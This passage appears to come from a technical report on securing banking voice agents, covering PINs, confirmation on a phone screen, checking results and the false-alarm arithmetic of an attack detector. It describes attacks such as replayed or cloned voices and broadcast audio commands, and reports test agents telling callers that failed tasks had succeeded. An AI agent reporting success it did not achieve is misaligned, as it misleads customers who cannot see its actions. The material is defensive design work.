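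A secret code is stronger confirmation than "yes" if the customer doesn't say it aloud. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) describes an agent that checks whether the call comes from a registered number, then asks for a PIN before it activates or blocks a card. The customer can type the PIN or say it. People nearby can hear a spoken PIN, and an attacker can replay it later. Typing the PIN avoids both problems, but it still only identifies the customer and doesn't confirm the order. A customer who thinks the payment is 15 euros could enter the right PIN and approve a payment of 50.

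### Confirmation on a phone screen

A second channel can confirm both the speaker and the action. For example, a bank's app can show "50 euros to Anna, Friday" and have the customer press a button to approve it. An attacker who controls only the audio cannot press the button, and a customer who said "fifteen" can see the mistake. NIST requires a deliberate step, such as pushing a button, when a biometric reading alone wouldn't show that the person meant to authenticate.

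The details of the design determine whether the second channel is really separate:

- The screen must show the values in the tool call that is waiting at the commit point. A summary written by the voice model could repeat the voice model's mistake or leave out a second order.
- The agent must be unable to press the button. This matters on phones where the agent can operate other apps, such as the one Liu and colleagues attacked.
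- The bank must use contact details it already holds. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud with synthetic media, warns against using a number or link supplied during the suspicious conversation, and cites similar FBI advice from 2025.

Text messages and phone calls are weaker second channels than an app. NIST classes authentication over the public telephone network as "restricted", so an organisation using it must accept the risk and offer an alternative. A screen also doesn't suit a customer who is driving or cannot see it. For large company payments, *Synthetic Trust Attacks* recommends approval by two people who each check the request independently.

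### Checking the result

Even a correctly authorised order may not have the intended result. Xu and colleagues identify three points at which a system can catch errors: before it sends the order, after it receives the result and before it tells the user the action succeeded. For the transfer, the bank's software should check that there is exactly one new payment with the right amount, payee and date before the agent says "done".

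Callers are poor judges of whether an agent has succeeded, because they can hear it say a task is done but can't see what it did. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the simulated caller considered 2,072 calls successful, but 1,122 of them (54.2 percent) had failed. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary use. A real customer can also check the result in the bank's app.

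The check must use the right record and compare the result with the right details. In three of the tasks, which no agent solved, the customer's bill was paid but an instalment on a separate payment plan was overdue. The agents read the billing record and reported that nothing was owed. Comparing the payment with the agent's own order can also miss an error. If the agent misheard the amount as "fifty", a payment of 50 euros will still match the order. The software should instead compare the result with the details the customer approved on the screen.

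### Reserving checks for irreversible actions

The table gives rough estimates of how much time each check would add to the bank call. The estimate for checking the result is based on the delay of about 1 s that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured for tool calls.

| Check | Extra time | Customer's effort | Protects against mishearing | Protects against another voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | None after enrolment | None after enrolment | No | Partly; weak against clones |
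| Spoken read-back | 6 s | Listen and answer | Yes | Only if the customer objects |
| PIN on the keypad | 6 s | Remember and type | No | Yes, if the PIN is secret |
| Details on a phone screen | 12 s | Read and press | Yes | Yes |
| Spending limit | None below the limit | None below the limit | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Checking the result | 1 s | None | Only against approved details | Only against approved details |

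Confirming every action would make the agent tedious to use, but a single check at the end can catch an error too late. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with agents that carry out long tasks on a computer screen. Their method weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a study with 48 people, 81 percent preferred checks chosen this way to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54 percent less time. Participants could review a visual record of the agent's steps, which a phone call doesn't provide, so the time saved may differ for voice agents.

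A simpler version of the calculation works for a single spoken order. A confirmation is worth its cost if

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the order is wrong, q is the share of wrong orders that the confirmation would catch, L is the loss from a wrong order and c is the cost of asking. Both L and c are measured here in seconds of the customer's time.

Suppose that 5 percent of balance enquiries go wrong and repeating one takes 10 s. Even a perfect confirmation would save an average of only 0.5 s per enquiry, so a 6 s read-back isn't worthwhile. A payment to a new payee might go wrong only 1 percent of the time, but recovering the money could take two hours of calls. If a confirmation screen takes 12 s and catches 90 percent of these errors, it saves an average of 65 s per payment. When an attacker can supply the "yes" too, a spoken question catches almost no attacks, so it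 isn't worth asking for security, however short it is.

A transfer between the customer's own accounts needs less protection, because the customer can reverse it. The agent can make the transfer, announce the amount and offer to undo it. Hooper and colleagues separate tools that read data from tools that change it, but changes that the customer can easily undo should therefore also be separated from those that may be permanent.

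### One attack in 10,000 commands

An attack detector could decide when to ask, but as the earlier cafeteria example showed, most of its alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is an attack and that the detector catches 80 percent of attacks. CADV exceeded that rate for several types of attack. Suppose also that it gives false alarms for 14 percent of legitimate commands, as CADV did in the cafeteria. For every 10,000 commands, the expected numbers are:

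- attacks caught: 1 × 0.80 = 0.8
- legitimate commands challenged: 9,999 × 0.14 ≈ 1,400

About one alarm in 1,750 is real. If the bank blocks the command at every alarm, it turns away 1,400 legitimate orders to stop less than one attack. If it instead asks for a 12 s check on the phone, customers spend a total of 4 hours and 40 minutes on false alarms and may learn to press "approve" without reading.

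Even in a quieter place, false alarms would far outnumber caught attacks. At the 0.5 percent false-alarm rate CADV had in street traffic, there would be about 50 false alarms for every 0.8 attacks caught. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 12,500 legitimate commands. CADV gave no false alarms in 200 requests at a station, but that is far too few requests to establish such a low rate.

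Now suppose only 200 of the 10,000 commands are irreversible, and the attacker wants one of those. If the bank confirms only the ones the detector flags, it spends less than 6 minutes checking 28 false alarms but misses a fifth of the attacks. Confirming all 200 on the phone takes 40 minutes and doesn't depend on the detector. The bank should therefore always confirm irreversible actions on the phone. The detector is more useful for commands that normally go through without confirmation but could still cause some harm, such as a payment to an existing payee, where an alarm can trigger a check on the phone. Liu and colleagues suggest the question "Did you ask me to execute...?", but if the customer answers aloud, the attacker can answer too.

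Blocking makes sense when the bank has stronger evidence than one alarm from one microphone. For example, a broadcast attack could produce the same unusual order in hundreds of calls within a minute. The one-in-10,000 assumption would then no longer hold, and the bank could suspend voice payments while leaving its app available.
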